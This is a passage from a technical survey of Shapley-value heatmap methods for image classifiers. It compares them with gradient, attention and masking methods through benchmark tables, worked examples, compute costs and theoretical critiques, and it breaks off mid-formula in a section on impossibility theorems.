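ViT Shapley's deletion score for a ViT-Base on ImageNette is 0.691 in its own paper and 0.812 in the rerun in *Gnothi Seauton*. The explainer's training settings can't fully explain the gap, because scores also rose for methods that need no explainer, from 0.793 to 0.852 for the last layer's attention and from 0.860 to 0.896 for RISE. The classifier, the surrogate or the choice of images must also have contributed. Only scores from the same experiment are comparable, since a new method that scored 0.75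 would beat ViT Shapley in one set of results and lose to it in the other.

Even within one experiment, scores for different classifiers may not be comparable. Hesse and colleagues warn that a model's deletion score can change just because its confidence does. If we halve all of the dog classifier's logits, its predictions and the ranking of the patches stay the same, but both scores improve: AOPC rises from 0.31 to 0.38 and the average log-odds falls from 1 to 0.5.

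Fan and colleagues test post-hoc methods on ordinary networks but their own method on a retrained one. The retrained network adds up the scores of the visible patches, so its logits may shrink faster as patches are removed. This could explain some of their method's advantage in AOPC and log-odds, even if it ranked the patches no better. It would be fairer to test the post-hoc methods on the retrained network too.

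### Tests with known answers

Synthetic images let researchers decide in advance which parts matter. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* places circles, squares and triangles on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books and treats the shape as the correct explanation. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) distinguish the truth about how the data was made from the truth about what the model uses. A network trained on the shapes may have learned something else. *XAI-Units* (2025) therefore argues that answers derived from synthetic data are trustworthy only if the model is handcrafted to follow the same rule as the data.

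The artificial model in the ShapBPT experiments meets this condition, but its lack of interactions makes it an easy case for Shapley values.

Another approach keeps a trained network but removes parts of the image without leaving a grey square or hole. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) does this with 50 species of cartoon-like birds, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, wings and tail. To remove a bird's beak, the same scene is rendered again without one. The training images include birds with missing parts, so the altered images resemble those the network was trained on. A part's importance is the drop in the logit when it is removed. The main test of a heatmap's values is the rank correlation between these drops and the heatmap's totals for the parts.

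The tests covered 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods, including LIME and RISE but no method designed to compute Shapley values. All 24 did poorly on this measure. Many heatmaps highlighted the important parts but didn't rank them reliably by importance.

The 2024 ImageNet benchmark had similar results. The best method tested on the standard ResNet-50 had a rank correlation of only 0.255. With 64 patches instead of 16, most methods scored between 0 and 0.06, so the test could hardly distinguish them, and 196 patches would probably make it even less informative. BagNet, which adds up the evidence from small patches, reached 0.797. The benchmark included neither KernelSHAP nor ViT Shapley. A more recent comparison by Nishankar and colleagues includes GradientSHAP, a gradient-based approximation of Shapley values, but relies on the usual proxies instead of known answers.

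Adding Shapley methods to these benchmarks would not be enough for a fair test, because both define the "correct" importance of a part as its leave-one-out value. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues use the same definition. The leave-one-out value equals the Shapley value for an additive model, which helps to explain BagNet's success. When parts interact, the two values can rank them in opposite orders.

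In the earlier example, the dog's two ears score 5 each alone and 6 together. If we add a nose that always contributes 2, hiding one ear lowers the logit by 1 and hiding the nose lowers it by 2. The Shapley values are 3 for each ear and 2 for the nose. The rank correlation between the drops and the Shapley values is −1, so an exact Shapley heatmap would get the worst possible score.

The bird images could provide a better test. Five parts have only 32 combinations, so one could render them all, run the network on each, and compute exact Shapley values for the parts without masking. Comparing heatmaps with both these values and the leave-one-out drops would separate a Shapley method's errors from differences that arise because it defines importance differently from leave-one-out.

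## How do Shapley explanations compare with gradient, attention and other methods?

Gradient-based methods are the most common way to make heatmaps for image classifiers, according to Jethani and colleagues. Grad-CAM, for example, takes one forward and one backward pass, while paired KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values, needs at least 300,000 forward passes to converge on a ViT-Base. Shapley values therefore need to give noticeably better heatmaps to justify the extra computation or training.

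### Gradients and fading images

A gradient is the rate at which a logit changes when an input changes slightly. One backward pass computes this rate for every pixel, and the simplest gradient heatmap shows these rates directly.

The dog image shows how gradients relate to Shapley values if its patches can fade in gradually. Let a, b and c be the visibility of the head, the body and the grass, from 0 (hidden) to 1 (fully visible), and suppose the logit is

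4a + 2b + 3ab + ac + 3abc

The coefficients are the Harsanyi credits from the first section, so setting each letter to 0 or 1 gives the original table of scores. With everything visible, the gradient is 11 for the head, 8 for the body and 4 for the grass. These are the leave-one-out drops, which add up to 23 instead of 13.

Integrated gradients avoid this double counting. The method fades in the whole image from a baseline and multiplies each pixel's average gradient during the fade by the pixel's change from the baseline. When the visibility of all three patches is t, the head's gradient is 4 + 4t + 3t², which averages 7 between t = 0 and t = 1. The averages for the body and the grass are 4.5 and 1.5, so the results equal the Shapley values.

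This connection comes from the Aumann-Shapley value, which Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley developed in the 1970s for games with a continuum of tiny players. Integrated gradients apply it to pixel values, as if each pixel could join the game a little at a time.

However, the match with the ordinary Shapley values depends on how the logit behaves while the image is partly faded. If the term 3ab were 3ab², every coalition's score, and so the Shapley values, would stay the same, but integrated gradients would give 6.5, 5 and 1.5. Integrated gradients depend on the network's response to faded photographs, while Shapley values depend on its response to photographs with missing patches, and ordinary training includes neither kind of image. A black baseline also gives black pixels an attribution of zero, as black masking does.

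Computers approximate the average with a limited number of steps, each of which takes a forward and a backward pass. For each step, the SHAP software's gradient explainer picks a random image from the dataset as the baseline and a random fade level, and it then averages the results across steps. *Interpretable Computer Vision Models through Adversarial Training* (2023) uses this method, known as expected gradients, to approximate Shapley values. Expected gradients depend less on any one baseline, but the network has to process blends of two photographs.

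Grad-CAM works with activation maps from a late layer instead of pixels. Each map shows how strongly one feature is present at each position. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each map to get the map's weight, adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero. The resulting heatmap has the resolution of the layer, which is only 7 by 7 for the last stage of a standard ResNet-50.

### Is Grad-CAM already a Shapley method?

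Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, argues that class activation maps, the family that includes Grad-CAM, approximate Shapley values. The players are the positions in the activation maps, and hiding a player sets all features at its position to zero. Cai replaces the rest of the network with its first-order approximation, a linear function with the same gradient at the complete image. A linear function has no interactions, so the Shapley value of each position is simply

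φⱼ = sum over all maps of (gradient at position j × activation at position j)

HiResCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, computes this sum and then removes negative values. Grad-CAM first averages the gradients over each map, which generally changes the result. The two methods agree in the layer directly before global average pooling, which averages each map into one number, because all positions in a map have the same gradient there.

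In a standard ResNet, the logit is a linear function of the features in that layer, so the values are exact for Cai's game. But they are exact only because the earlier layers have already combined information from different parts of the image. The features at the grass position may contain evidence about the dog's head, so removing them is not the same as hiding the grass in the photograph.

The network of Fan and colleagues turns each patch's features into class scores and sums them, so if its final layer is linear, its heatmap is a class activation map. The scores would be Shapley values for Cai's game even without the Shapley loss. The loss is needed to make them Shapley values for the game in which patches are removed from the image.

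In earlier layers, interactions remain and the first-order approximation can be poor. For the dog, it gives 11, 8 and 4 again. Cai's own method, ShapleyCAM, adds a second-order term:

φⱼ = gradient × xⱼ − ½ × (x × H × xⱼ)

Here x contains all features, xⱼ contains only those at position j, and the Hessian H describes how the gradient changes. For the dog, the formula gives 6, 3.5 and 0.5. Each value is 1 too low because the formula divides the credits of pairs correctly but omits the three-way credit. ShapleyCAM needs only one more backward pass than Grad-CAM.

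ShapleyCAM's measured gains over Grad-CAM are very small. In Cai's tests on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using the layer before pooling in a ResNet-50, a combined quality score was 78.77 for ShapleyCAM, 78.64 for Grad-CAM and 48.77 for random map weights. The second-order term can hardly matter at this layer, because the logit is linear in the layer's activations and any remaining curvature comes from the softmax.

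The choice of score makes a more visible difference. Using the logit, Grad-CAM highlighted a boxer dog when asked about the tiger cat in the same picture. Cai proves that a heatmap for the probability of class c, before the removal of negative values, is

E(probability of c) = p(c) × Σ p(k) × [ E(logit of c) − E(logit of k) ]

with the sum running over the other classes k. The differences remove evidence that the classes share and count evidence for the boxer against the cat. But when the network is almost certain, all the p(k) are close to zero and the heatmap vanishes. This happened with a picture of an axolotl that a ResNet-18 recognised with a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵. Cai therefore uses the logit plus the logarithm of the probability as the score.

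### Attention and relevance

A vision transformer computes attention weights between its tokens, and attention methods turn these into a heatmap. Attention rollout adds up the weights of the attention heads in each layer and multiplies the results across layers. Suppose the class token has a weight of 0.5 on the token for the head in the image in the last layer, and that token has a weight of 0.4 on the grass in the layer before. This route gives the grass 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Rollout needs only a forward pass, but it gives the same heatmap for every class. It also ignores what the tokens contain and how the other parts of each layer change them.

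Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with one class's score and passes it backwards through the network. Each unit divides its share among its inputs according to how much they contributed. Hila Chefer and colleagues adapted the method to vision transformers in 2021 by combining these shares with gradients of the attention weights. Their version takes one forward and one modified backward pass per class.

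TokenTM, from 2024, also accounts for how each layer changes the length and direction of the tokens. A patch can receive a lot of attention and still contribute little if the layer shrinks its token. TokenTM doesn't process any masked images, so it takes far less computation than methods that do.

### Methods that hide patches

Leave-one-out, LIME and RISE need no backward pass, and each forward pass returns a score for every class. For 196 patches, leave-one-out needs 197 passes, including one for the complete image. LIME usually needs hundreds or thousands of passes. It solves almost the same regression as KernelSHAP, but it gives more weight to coalitions close to the complete image, so its results are generally not Shapley values.

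RISE gives each patch the model's average score over the random masks in which the patch is visible. With all eight masks of the dog image, the head gets 7.75, the body 6.5 and the grass 5. The grass's value is high because the head and the body are often visible along with it. Subtracting the average score when a patch is hidden would lower the three values to 6.75, 4.25 and 1.25. These are the Banzhaf values, which are related to Shapley values but weight all coalitions equally. RISE leaves out this subtraction, so it can rank patches well while giving even useless patches a positive value.

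### FastSHAP against gradients

Jethani and colleagues compared eight methods on a ResNet-50 with CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, using a 14 by 14 grid of patches. For 1,000 images, they removed or revealed patches in order of importance and measured how often the prediction still agreed with the original model's. A separate network, trained on randomly masked images, made the predictions on the partly masked images. The table shows the areas under the resulting curves, where lower is better for exclusion (removing patches) and higher is better for inclusion (revealing them).

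| Method | CIFAR-10, exclusion | CIFAR-10, inclusion | Imagenette, exclusion | Imagenette, inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| KernelSHAP, surrogate | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| KernelSHAP, zeroed pixels | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
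| DeepSHAP | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| CXPlain | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

FastSHAP has the best exclusion scores, but its lead over Grad-CAM on Imagenette is only 0.01, and the confidence intervals overlap (0.49 to 0.52 versus 0.50 to 0.53). The lead is clearer for inclusion on Imagenette and for exclusion on CIFAR-10.

CXPlain also trains an explainer, with the same network design as FastSHAP, but its attributions are not based on Shapley values. FastSHAP scored better in all four columns, so its results can't come only from using a trained network.

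Using a surrogate model instead of zeroing pixels improved KernelSHAP's exclusion score by 0.10 on CIFAR-10 and 0.07 on Imagenette. The Imagenette gain is far larger than the difference between FastSHAP and Grad-CAM on that dataset. Part of the improvement may come from the surrogate's similarity to the network used for scoring, since both were trained to reproduce the original model's predictions from masked images.

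DeepSHAP, a faster approximation of Shapley values designed for neural networks, did much worse than Grad-CAM on exclusion. Approximating Shapley values therefore does not guarantee better results than other methods. The KernelSHAP results come from the SHAP software's default settings and are visibly noisy, so the experiment does not show how exact Shapley values would have done.

### ViT Shapley on photographs and X-rays

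Covert and colleagues compared ViT Shapley with a larger set of methods. They used 1,000 ImageNette images and MURA X-rays that the classifier had labelled abnormal, and ran the insertion and deletion tests on the surrogate. The last column of the table shows the average insertion score across the other nine ImageNette classes.

| Method | ImageNette, insertion | ImageNette, deletion | MURA, insertion | MURA, deletion | ImageNette, insertion for other classes |
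|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Shapley | 0.985 | 0.691 | 0.971 | 0.307 | 0.093 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.967 | 0.779 | 0.900 | 0.551 | 0.004 |
| Last layer's attention | 0.962 | 0.793 | 0.890 | 0.592 | – |
| Plain gradient | 0.950 | 0.808 | 0.890 | 0.537 | 0.006 |
| RISE | 0.977 | 0.860 | 0.957 | 0.573 | 0.023 |
| Attention rollout | 0.938 | 0.880 | 0.845 | 0.692 | – |
| Leave-one-out | 0.969 | 0.917 | 0.926 | 0.694 | 0.013 |
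| Integrated gradients | 0.967 | 0.930 | 0.897 | 0.796 | 0.008 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.914 | 0.937 | 0.899 | 0.681 | 0.021 |
| Random order | 0.951 | 0.951 | 0.849 | 0.847 | 0.005 |

ViT Shapley has the best score in every column. Its advantage is largest for deletion on the X-rays, where it scored 0.307 and the next best method, the plain gradient, scored 0.537. The insertion scores on ImageNette are harder to interpret because even a random order scored 0.951, which leaves little room for improvement.

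Grad-CAM did worse than a random order on ImageNette insertion, possibly because it reveals one compact area first, while a random order soon gives a sparse view of the whole object. This might also explain why the noisy KernelSHAP heatmaps did so well on inclusion in the FastSHAP experiment.

Grad-CAM's results also depend heavily on the network. It nearly matched FastSHAP on Imagenette exclusion with a ResNet-50, but its deletion score here is close to random. Grad-CAM was designed for convolutional layers, so Covert and colleagues had to choose which part of the transformer to use instead. The version in the table mostly outperformed one that used attention weights.

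For SmoothGrad, the choice of implementation made an even larger difference. In their main comparison, Covert and colleagues computed it from the patch embeddings, and it scored 0.942 for deletion on ImageNette, barely better than a random order. Computed from the pixels, it scored 0.779, the same as relevance propagation and one of the two best results among ViT Shapley's rivals. The main results therefore understate how well SmoothGrad can perform, though ViT Shapley beats both versions.

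The methods differ more fundamentally when they explain classes other than the one pictured. If a picture shows a dog, raising the probability of "church" requires revealing the patches that don't look like a dog. Covert and colleagues found that most other methods produced similar heatmaps for all classes, so following their rankings reveals the dog first, whichever class is being explained. ViT Shapley's explainer learns separate values for each class, which can be positive or negative. RISE did best among the other methods here because its ranking also depends on the class, even though its values are all positive.

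Even ViT Shapley seems to miss much of this information. On the 100 images with converged KernelSHAP values, those values had an insertion score of 0.158 for other classes, compared with 0.093 for ViT Shapley.

ViT Shapley's lead held up in further tests. It had better deletion scores than every rival for transformers from ViT-Tiny to ViT-Large. On the Oxford-IIIT Pets dataset, its deletion score was 0.388, compared with 0.466 for relevance propagation, although RISE matched it on insertion (0.946 against 0.945). With a classifier trained on masked images from the start, ViT Shapley scored 0.736 on deletion and RISE came second with 0.793. That lead of 0.057 is smaller than the 0.088 in the main experiment, but it doesn't depend on a surrogate.

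### Joint training on ImageNet

Fan and colleagues compared their jointly trained networks with 20 other combinations of method and network on ImageNet. The table shows AOPC and SaCo (higher is better), log-odds (lower is better), and mean IoU, which is the overlap between the heatmap and the object's outline. They measured mean IoU on a separate set of images with marked outlines.

| Method and network | AOPC | Log-odds | SaCo | Mean IoU |
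|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, ViT-Base | 0.547 | −4.18 | 0.119 | 45.1% |
| Attention rollout, ViT-Base | 0.671 | −5.19 | 0.289 | 39.3% |
| ViT Shapley, ViT-Base | 0.676 | −5.06 | 0.410 | 58.2% |
| Relevance propagation, ViT-Base | 0.715 | −5.59 | 0.441 | 61.0% |
| TokenTM, ViT-Base | 0.755 | −5.67 | 0.483 | 64.8% |
| Grad-CAM, ResNet-50 | 0.604 | −4.28 | 0.218 | 45.3% |
| Integrated gradients, ResNet-50 | 0.643 | −4.69 | 0.293 | 40.8% |
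| FastSHAP, ResNet-50 | 0.683 | −4.98 | 0.320 | 56.7% |
| B-cosified ViT-Base | 0.712 | −5.47 | 0.432 | 60.4% |
| BagNet | 0.794 | −5.86 | 0.512 | 66.8% |
| HarsanyiNet | 0.798 | −5.90 | 0.515 | 66.0% |
| Fan and colleagues, ViT-Base | 0.803 | −5.99 | 0.520 | 66.4% |
| Fan and colleagues, ResNet-50 | 0.806 | −6.04 | 0.519 | 67.0% |

The joint method has the best AOPC, log-odds and SaCo scores, and its ResNet also has the best overlap. But the table compares networks as well as explanations, because each self-explaining model explains its own predictions, while ViT Shapley and TokenTM explain an ordinary ViT-Base. A network whose patches interact less is easier to explain. This probably helps BagNet, which computes no Shapley values but has the fourth-best AOPC, behind HarsanyiNet and the two jointly trained networks.

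The margins at the top are also small. The jointly trained ViT beats HarsanyiNet by 0.005 in AOPC, and the table gives no confidence intervals. A network's confidence can't drop by more than its starting value, so HarsanyiNet's average drop of 0.798 means its average confidence on the complete test images was at least 0.798. If the jointly trained network started half a percentage point more confident, that alone could account for the difference.

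The same caution applies to the overlap scores. BagNet scores 66.77%, slightly higher than the 66.38% of Fan and colleagues' ViT, although they write that their method consistently outperforms the others.

The jointly trained ViT classifies far more ImageNet images correctly than BagNet and HarsanyiNet, and its explanations score about as well as theirs. Training the same network without the Shapley loss and using its patch scores as a heatmap would show how much the loss contributes to the explanation scores.

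### Why does ViT Shapley lose to relevance propagation?

In Fan and colleagues' results, ViT Shapley does worse than relevance propagation on AOPC (0.676 versus 0.715), the log-odds score and SaCo. Covert and colleagues found that ViT Shapley did better on all three of their datasets, even though both groups used Chefer's version of relevance propagation. The disagreement has several possible explanations, and the published numbers aren't enough to tell which is right.

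The two studies may have scored masked images with different networks. Covert and colleagues used the surrogate that ViT Shapley had learned to explain, while Fan and colleagues list ViT Shapley as an explanation of an ordinary ViT-Base. If Fan and colleagues also used that ViT-Base for scoring, ViT Shapley was at a disadvantage, because it explains a model that responds differently to missing patches. However, ViT Shapley stayed ahead when Covert and colleagues scored with a separate network, although that network had also been trained on masked images.

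Training could be another reason. An ImageNet explainer has to output 196,000 values per image, 100 times as many as for ImageNette. ImageNet also has about 1.28 million training images, 135 times as many as ImageNette. At the speed Covert and colleagues reported, 100 passes through those images would take about 107 days on the same two graphics cards. A much shorter training schedule might make the explainer less accurate. The rerun in *Gnothi Seauton* shows how much results can vary between implementations, even on ImageNette.

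The tests also remove different amounts of the image. AOPC averages the effect of removing the top-ranked pixels, while the deletion test tracks the score until the whole image is removed. This difference seems less likely to explain the reversal, because accuracy also fell faster with ViT Shapley than with the other methods when Covert and colleagues removed only a few patches from ImageNette images.

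FastSHAP's results make the conflict harder to explain. Fan and colleagues also tested it on ImageNet, and it still beat Grad-CAM and integrated gradients, as it had in Jethani and colleagues' experiments. If large-scale training or the scoring network were the whole problem, one might expect FastSHAP to do poorly too. Running both heatmaps through both sets of tests would separate the effects of the scoring and the explainer. Comparing the explainer's squared error with that of an equal split would show whether it had learned the Shapley values at all.

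### Explanations for image-text matching

The experiments with CLIP allow a fairer comparison. Fan and colleagues revealed or removed pixels in MS COCO images and measured how often the correct match ranked first. The table shows the areas under the resulting curves for their method and three of its rivals. GAME is an attention-based method, and ECLIP was designed for CLIP.

| Method | Insertion, image for a text | Insertion, text for an image | Deletion, image for a text | Deletion, text for an image |
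|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAME | 0.154 | 0.210 | 0.171 | 0.198 |
| ECLIP | 0.158 | 0.206 | 0.125 | 0.155 |
| B-cosified | 0.156 | 0.202 | 0.126 | 0.163 |
| Fan and colleagues | 0.168 | 0.218 | 0.118 | 0.140 |

Fan and colleagues' method also has the best scores when the correct match only has to be among the top five. Their model and the B-cosified one started from the same CLIP weights and trained on the same captioned images. Their accuracy on complete images is nearly equal, so differences in starting performance matter much less here than in the ImageNet table.

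The jointly trained model has a higher insertion score and a lower deletion score, which suggests that its heatmaps rank the pixels better. Training on masked images could also help a model recognise partial images, but that can't easily explain both results. It would raise the deletion score too, because the model would keep finding the correct match for longer as pixels disappear. Shrinking similarity scores are not a problem when searching for an image's caption, because multiplying that image's similarities to all captions by the same factor doesn't change their order.

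### Soft Local Completeness

Some newer methods fit attributions to masked images without aiming for Shapley values. In *Soft Local Completeness* (2025), Weiss Haddad, Barkan and colleagues argued that efficiency, which they call completeness, is too weak to guarantee a good explanation, because even a single-colour heatmap can satisfy it after rescaling. They instead try to make the attributions in each of many parts of the image add up to the model's response to that part.

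Their method, SLOC, starts with a heatmap and a set of random masks, and minimises

average over the masks of [ response to the visible part − sum of its attributions ]² / (2 × size of the visible part)

The response is the probability of the class minus its probability for a black image. Each step shares the error equally. If the head and body are visible with a response of 9, and both attributions start at zero, a full step on this mask sets each to 4.5. Other masks then correct the split between head and body. An additional term encourages neighbouring pixels to have similar values.

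This is close to the fitting problem behind KernelSHAP. It differs mainly in that it weights the coalitions differently, adds smoothing and does not constrain the total. Without smoothing, and with each patch visible in half of the masks, SLOC's formula gives the dog's head about 5.4, the body 3.0 and the grass 0.4. The ranking is the same as for the Shapley values, but the total is 8.75 instead of 13.

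SLOC needs only forward passes, one for each mask, and no trained explainer. The optimisation reuses the recorded responses instead of running the classifier again at each step. Weiss Haddad and colleagues report state-of-the-art results on several architectures. If these hold up, they suggest that fitting a heatmap to many masked images is valuable even without the weights that produce Shapley values.

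### What each heatmap costs

Covert and colleagues measured how long each method took to explain one image on the same graphics card. For the X-rays, with a single class to explain, attention rollout and ViT Shapley each took 10 milliseconds, Grad-CAM 26, integrated gradients 123, relevance propagation 156, leave-one-out 816 and RISE 8,171. Rollout and ViT Shapley were faster than Grad-CAM partly because they processed 16 images at a time, while Grad-CAM processed one.

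A trained explainer is much faster than gradient methods for comparing many classes, because gradient methods need a separate backward pass for each class. Grad-CAM's time rose to 276 milliseconds for the ten ImageNette classes and 986 milliseconds for the 37 pet breeds, while the time for ViT Shapley, a trained explainer, stayed between 10 and 11 milliseconds.

FastSHAP's speed advantage over Grad-CAM hardly matters when users need an explanation for only one class per image. In the FastSHAP experiments on Imagenette, Grad-CAM took 18 milliseconds per image and FastSHAP took 2.4, but FastSHAP also needed 146 minutes of training. It would have to explain about 560,000 images to make up for that time, so the reason to prefer it would have to be the quality of its heatmaps.

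The table lists the number of passes for an image with 196 patches. The integrated gradients and RISE numbers are the settings Covert and colleagues used, and the LIME number is the largest budget in the ShapBPT experiments.

| Method | Passes per image | Training needed | Separate heatmap for each class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 1 forward | None | No |
| Grad-CAM | 1 forward, 1 backward per class | None | Yes |
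| ShapleyCAM | 1 forward, 2 backward per class | None | Yes |
| Relevance propagation | 1 forward, 1 modified backward per class | None | Yes |
| Integrated gradients | 10 forward and 10 backward per class | None | Yes |
| Leave-one-out | 197 forward | None | Yes |
| LIME | 1,000 forward | None | Yes |
| RISE | 2,000 forward | None | Yes |
| SLOC | 1 forward per mask | None | Yes |
| Paired KernelSHAP, converged | 300,000 to 1,200,000 forward | Surrogate, if used | Yes |
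| FastSHAP, ViT Shapley | 1 forward through the explainer | Surrogate and explainer | Yes |
| Fan and colleagues | None beyond the prediction | Fine-tuning of the classifier | Yes |

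## What can a Shapley heatmap not show?

The original dog classifier and the additive model from the joint-training example have the same heatmap, with 7 for the head, 4.5 for the body and 1.5 for the grass. But the additive model scores the body alone at 4.5, while the original classifier scores it at 2.

Many other models would produce this same heatmap, because three patches have seven non-empty coalitions and three Shapley values can't determine seven scores. A real image split into 196 patches has about 10⁵⁹ scores but only 196 Shapley values. The heatmap shows only each patch's total, so a reader can't tell that the head's 7 includes half of the credit the head shares with the body.

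### Interactions between pairs

An interaction index measures how much two patches add together beyond what they add separately. The version that Grabisch and Roubens published in 1999 treats the pair as a single player and compares its value with the value of each patch when the other is permanently hidden:

I(i, j) = φ(i and j merged) − φ(i without j) − φ(j without i)

The head and the body have a Shapley value of 11 when merged into one player. The head's value is 4.5 in the game without the body, and the body's is 2 in the game without the head, so their interaction index is 11 − 4.5 − 2 = 4.5. The index is 2.5 for the head and the grass, and 1.5 for the body and the grass. All three are zero in the additive model, so the index does distinguish the two models. The index is negative for patches that provide the same evidence, such as two ears that score 5 each alone and 6 together.

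An image with 196 patches has 19,110 pairs, far too many to show in a heatmap, and each index is again an average over a huge number of coalitions. The pair indices also include interactions from larger groups. For example, the 4.5 includes half of the dog's three-way credit.

### MoXI: choosing a group

Someone who wants to know which patches work together may not need all these numbers. *Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions* (Sumiyasu, Kawamoto and Kera, 2024) proposes MoXI, which looks for a small group of patches. The insertion version starts with a blank image and at each step adds whichever remaining patch gives the highest score. The deletion version starts with the complete image and at each step removes the patch whose loss lowers the score most.

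Sumiyasu and colleagues show how this simple search relates to game theory. If S is the group so far, each insertion step picks the patch b with the largest sum of two terms:

[v(b) − v(no patches)] + [v(S and b) − v(S) − v(b) + v(no patches)]

The first bracket is what b adds to a blank image, and the second is b's interaction with S. Neither requires averaging over coalitions. In the earlier example with two ears and a nose, the ears have the two highest Shapley values and together score 6. MoXI picks one ear and then the nose, which together score 7.

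Ordering all 196 patches takes 19,306 model runs. Stopping after eight patches takes 1,540, while paired KernelSHAP needed 40,000 to match ViT Shapley's accuracy.

Sumiyasu and colleagues tested MoXI on 1,000 ImageNet images that a ViT-Tiny classified correctly. With only 4% of each image visible, or about eight patches, accuracy was 90% for the patches MoXI selected, 25% for those with the highest Shapley values, 4% for attention rollout and 2% for Grad-CAM. Hiding the 10% of patches selected by the deletion version lowered accuracy to 16%, while hiding those selected by Grad-CAM or rollout lowered it only to about 79%. The patches selected for insertion often included background, such as the water around a duck, whereas those selected for deletion were mostly on the object.

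They also created images that each contain four handwritten digits, labelled with the sum of the distinct digits, so a repeated digit counts only once. When two or three of the four digits were visible, the model was more accurate with the digits chosen by MoXI than with those chosen using Shapley values.

The ImageNet comparison favours MoXI because the test measures accuracy on partial images, and MoXI searches directly for partial images that score highly. The Shapley values were estimated with a sample size of 200 and may have been noisy. An image of eight scattered patches is also unusual, and a search through many such images may find some that score highly because of quirks in the network. The patches MoXI selects are enough for the prediction, but the model may have used other patches in the complete photograph.

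A greedy search can also miss the best group. Suppose one patch scores 3 alone and two others score 2 each, but those two score 10 together. MoXI picks the patch that scores 3 first, so it never scores the other two together without it. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with TRACE, which samples many fixed-size groups of regions, keeps the best groups, and samples their regions more often in the next round.

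For one version of CLIP with 64 image regions, starting a greedy search from TRACE's group raised the insertion score from 0.843 to 0.868. For another version, it raised the score from 0.668 to 0.685, but starting from pairs of larger regions gave 0.704. Gu and colleagues also used TRACE to correct vision-language models' wrong answers about whether an object was in a picture. A single mask per image corrected 255 of 270 answers by Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 288 of 300 by LLaVA-v1.5-7B.

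### Does a Shapley value answer the user's question?

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) argue in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that Shapley values are a poor match for what people want to know about feature importance. They find neither baseline nor conditional removal satisfactory. *O-Shap* rejected the symmetry and dummy axioms, but Kumar and colleagues object to linearity because, in their view, adding two games has little meaning for a model that is not itself a sum.

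A Shapley heatmap may not show how much the output would change if an input changed. One example is a model that multiplies independent inputs, each with an average of zero. If any input is hidden, the expected product is zero, so all inputs get equal shares of the output. With inputs of 10 and 0.1, the product is 1 and each input gets 0.5. But raising the second input by 1 would add 10 to the output, while raising the first by 1 would add only 0.1.

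Under conditional removal, duplicate features can also change the Shapley values without changing the model's predictions. Suppose a horse and a logo each score 6 alone and 8 together, so their Shapley values are 4 each. If we count an identical second logo as a third player, the horse drops to 3.33 and the two logos get 2.33 each, or 4.67 together. Images contain many near-duplicates, so this problem is likely to affect them too.

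Kumar and colleagues also point to social science research suggesting that people usually ask why one thing happened rather than another. Shapley values instead compare the output with an average prediction, which may not correspond to any situation people have in mind when they ask.

Shapley values also don't show people how to get a better result. Suppose a person's score is 2 − (x − 1)², where x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, so the average score is 0. Someone with x = 1 has a score of 2 and a Shapley value of 2. This score is the maximum, so any change in x would lower it, even though the large positive Shapley value may suggest raising x further.

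Kumar and colleagues cite a study by Kaur and others in which many data scientists misunderstood SHAP's output but still used it to decide whether a model was ready for deployment. Weerts and others found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether predictions were correct.

Someone who accepts these calculations can still find Shapley values useful for dividing a score. Both factors are needed to get a product of 1, so equal shares are a reasonable division, though they don't help in choosing which factor to raise. For images, subtracting the "cat" heatmap from the "dog" heatmap also partly answers the question of contrast, because it explains why the "dog" logit is higher. The problem with duplicates remains, as does the evidence that people misread the numbers.

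*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that exact Shapley values can be zero for relevant features and non-zero for irrelevant ones. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for Boolean functions with any number of variables, an irrelevant feature can rank above a relevant one.

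Suppose a model outputs 1 if an image contains a head or a body, and the image has a head but no body. The head guarantees the output, so the missing body is irrelevant by this definition. But if hidden parts are equally likely to be present or absent, the missing body gets a Shapley value of −1/8, because learning only that the body is missing lowers the expected output from 3/4 to 1/2. This is reasonable for a measure of evidence. The criticism matters to users who need to know which parts guarantee a decision, which a Shapley heatmap doesn't show.

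### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proves a theorem about the problem of predicting changes. The theorem applies to all attribution methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Completeness is efficiency measured from the model's average output on a baseline, so the features' values add up to the difference between the model's output and that average. Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the value it would have under its own function alone.

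A pixel's attribution does not determine whether the score would rise or fall if the pixel became slightly brighter. For a model with one input, let f(x) be the score for a pixel of brightness x, which is 0.8 in the picture and 0 in the baseline. By completeness, the attribution is f(0.8) − f(0). If these scores are 5 and 4, the attribution is 1, but f could be either rising or falling at 0.8. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this also holds for models with many inputs. For any attribution and any way the score might respond to small changes in one feature, there is a model that has both.

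The proof requires a feature that can vary continuously around its current value and a baseline that includes values outside the range of interest. The class of models must also be rich enough to contain certain piecewise linear functions, which ordinary neural networks with ReLU units can represent. If a user has to distinguish between two behaviours, such as rising and falling, from the attribution alone, then

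specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

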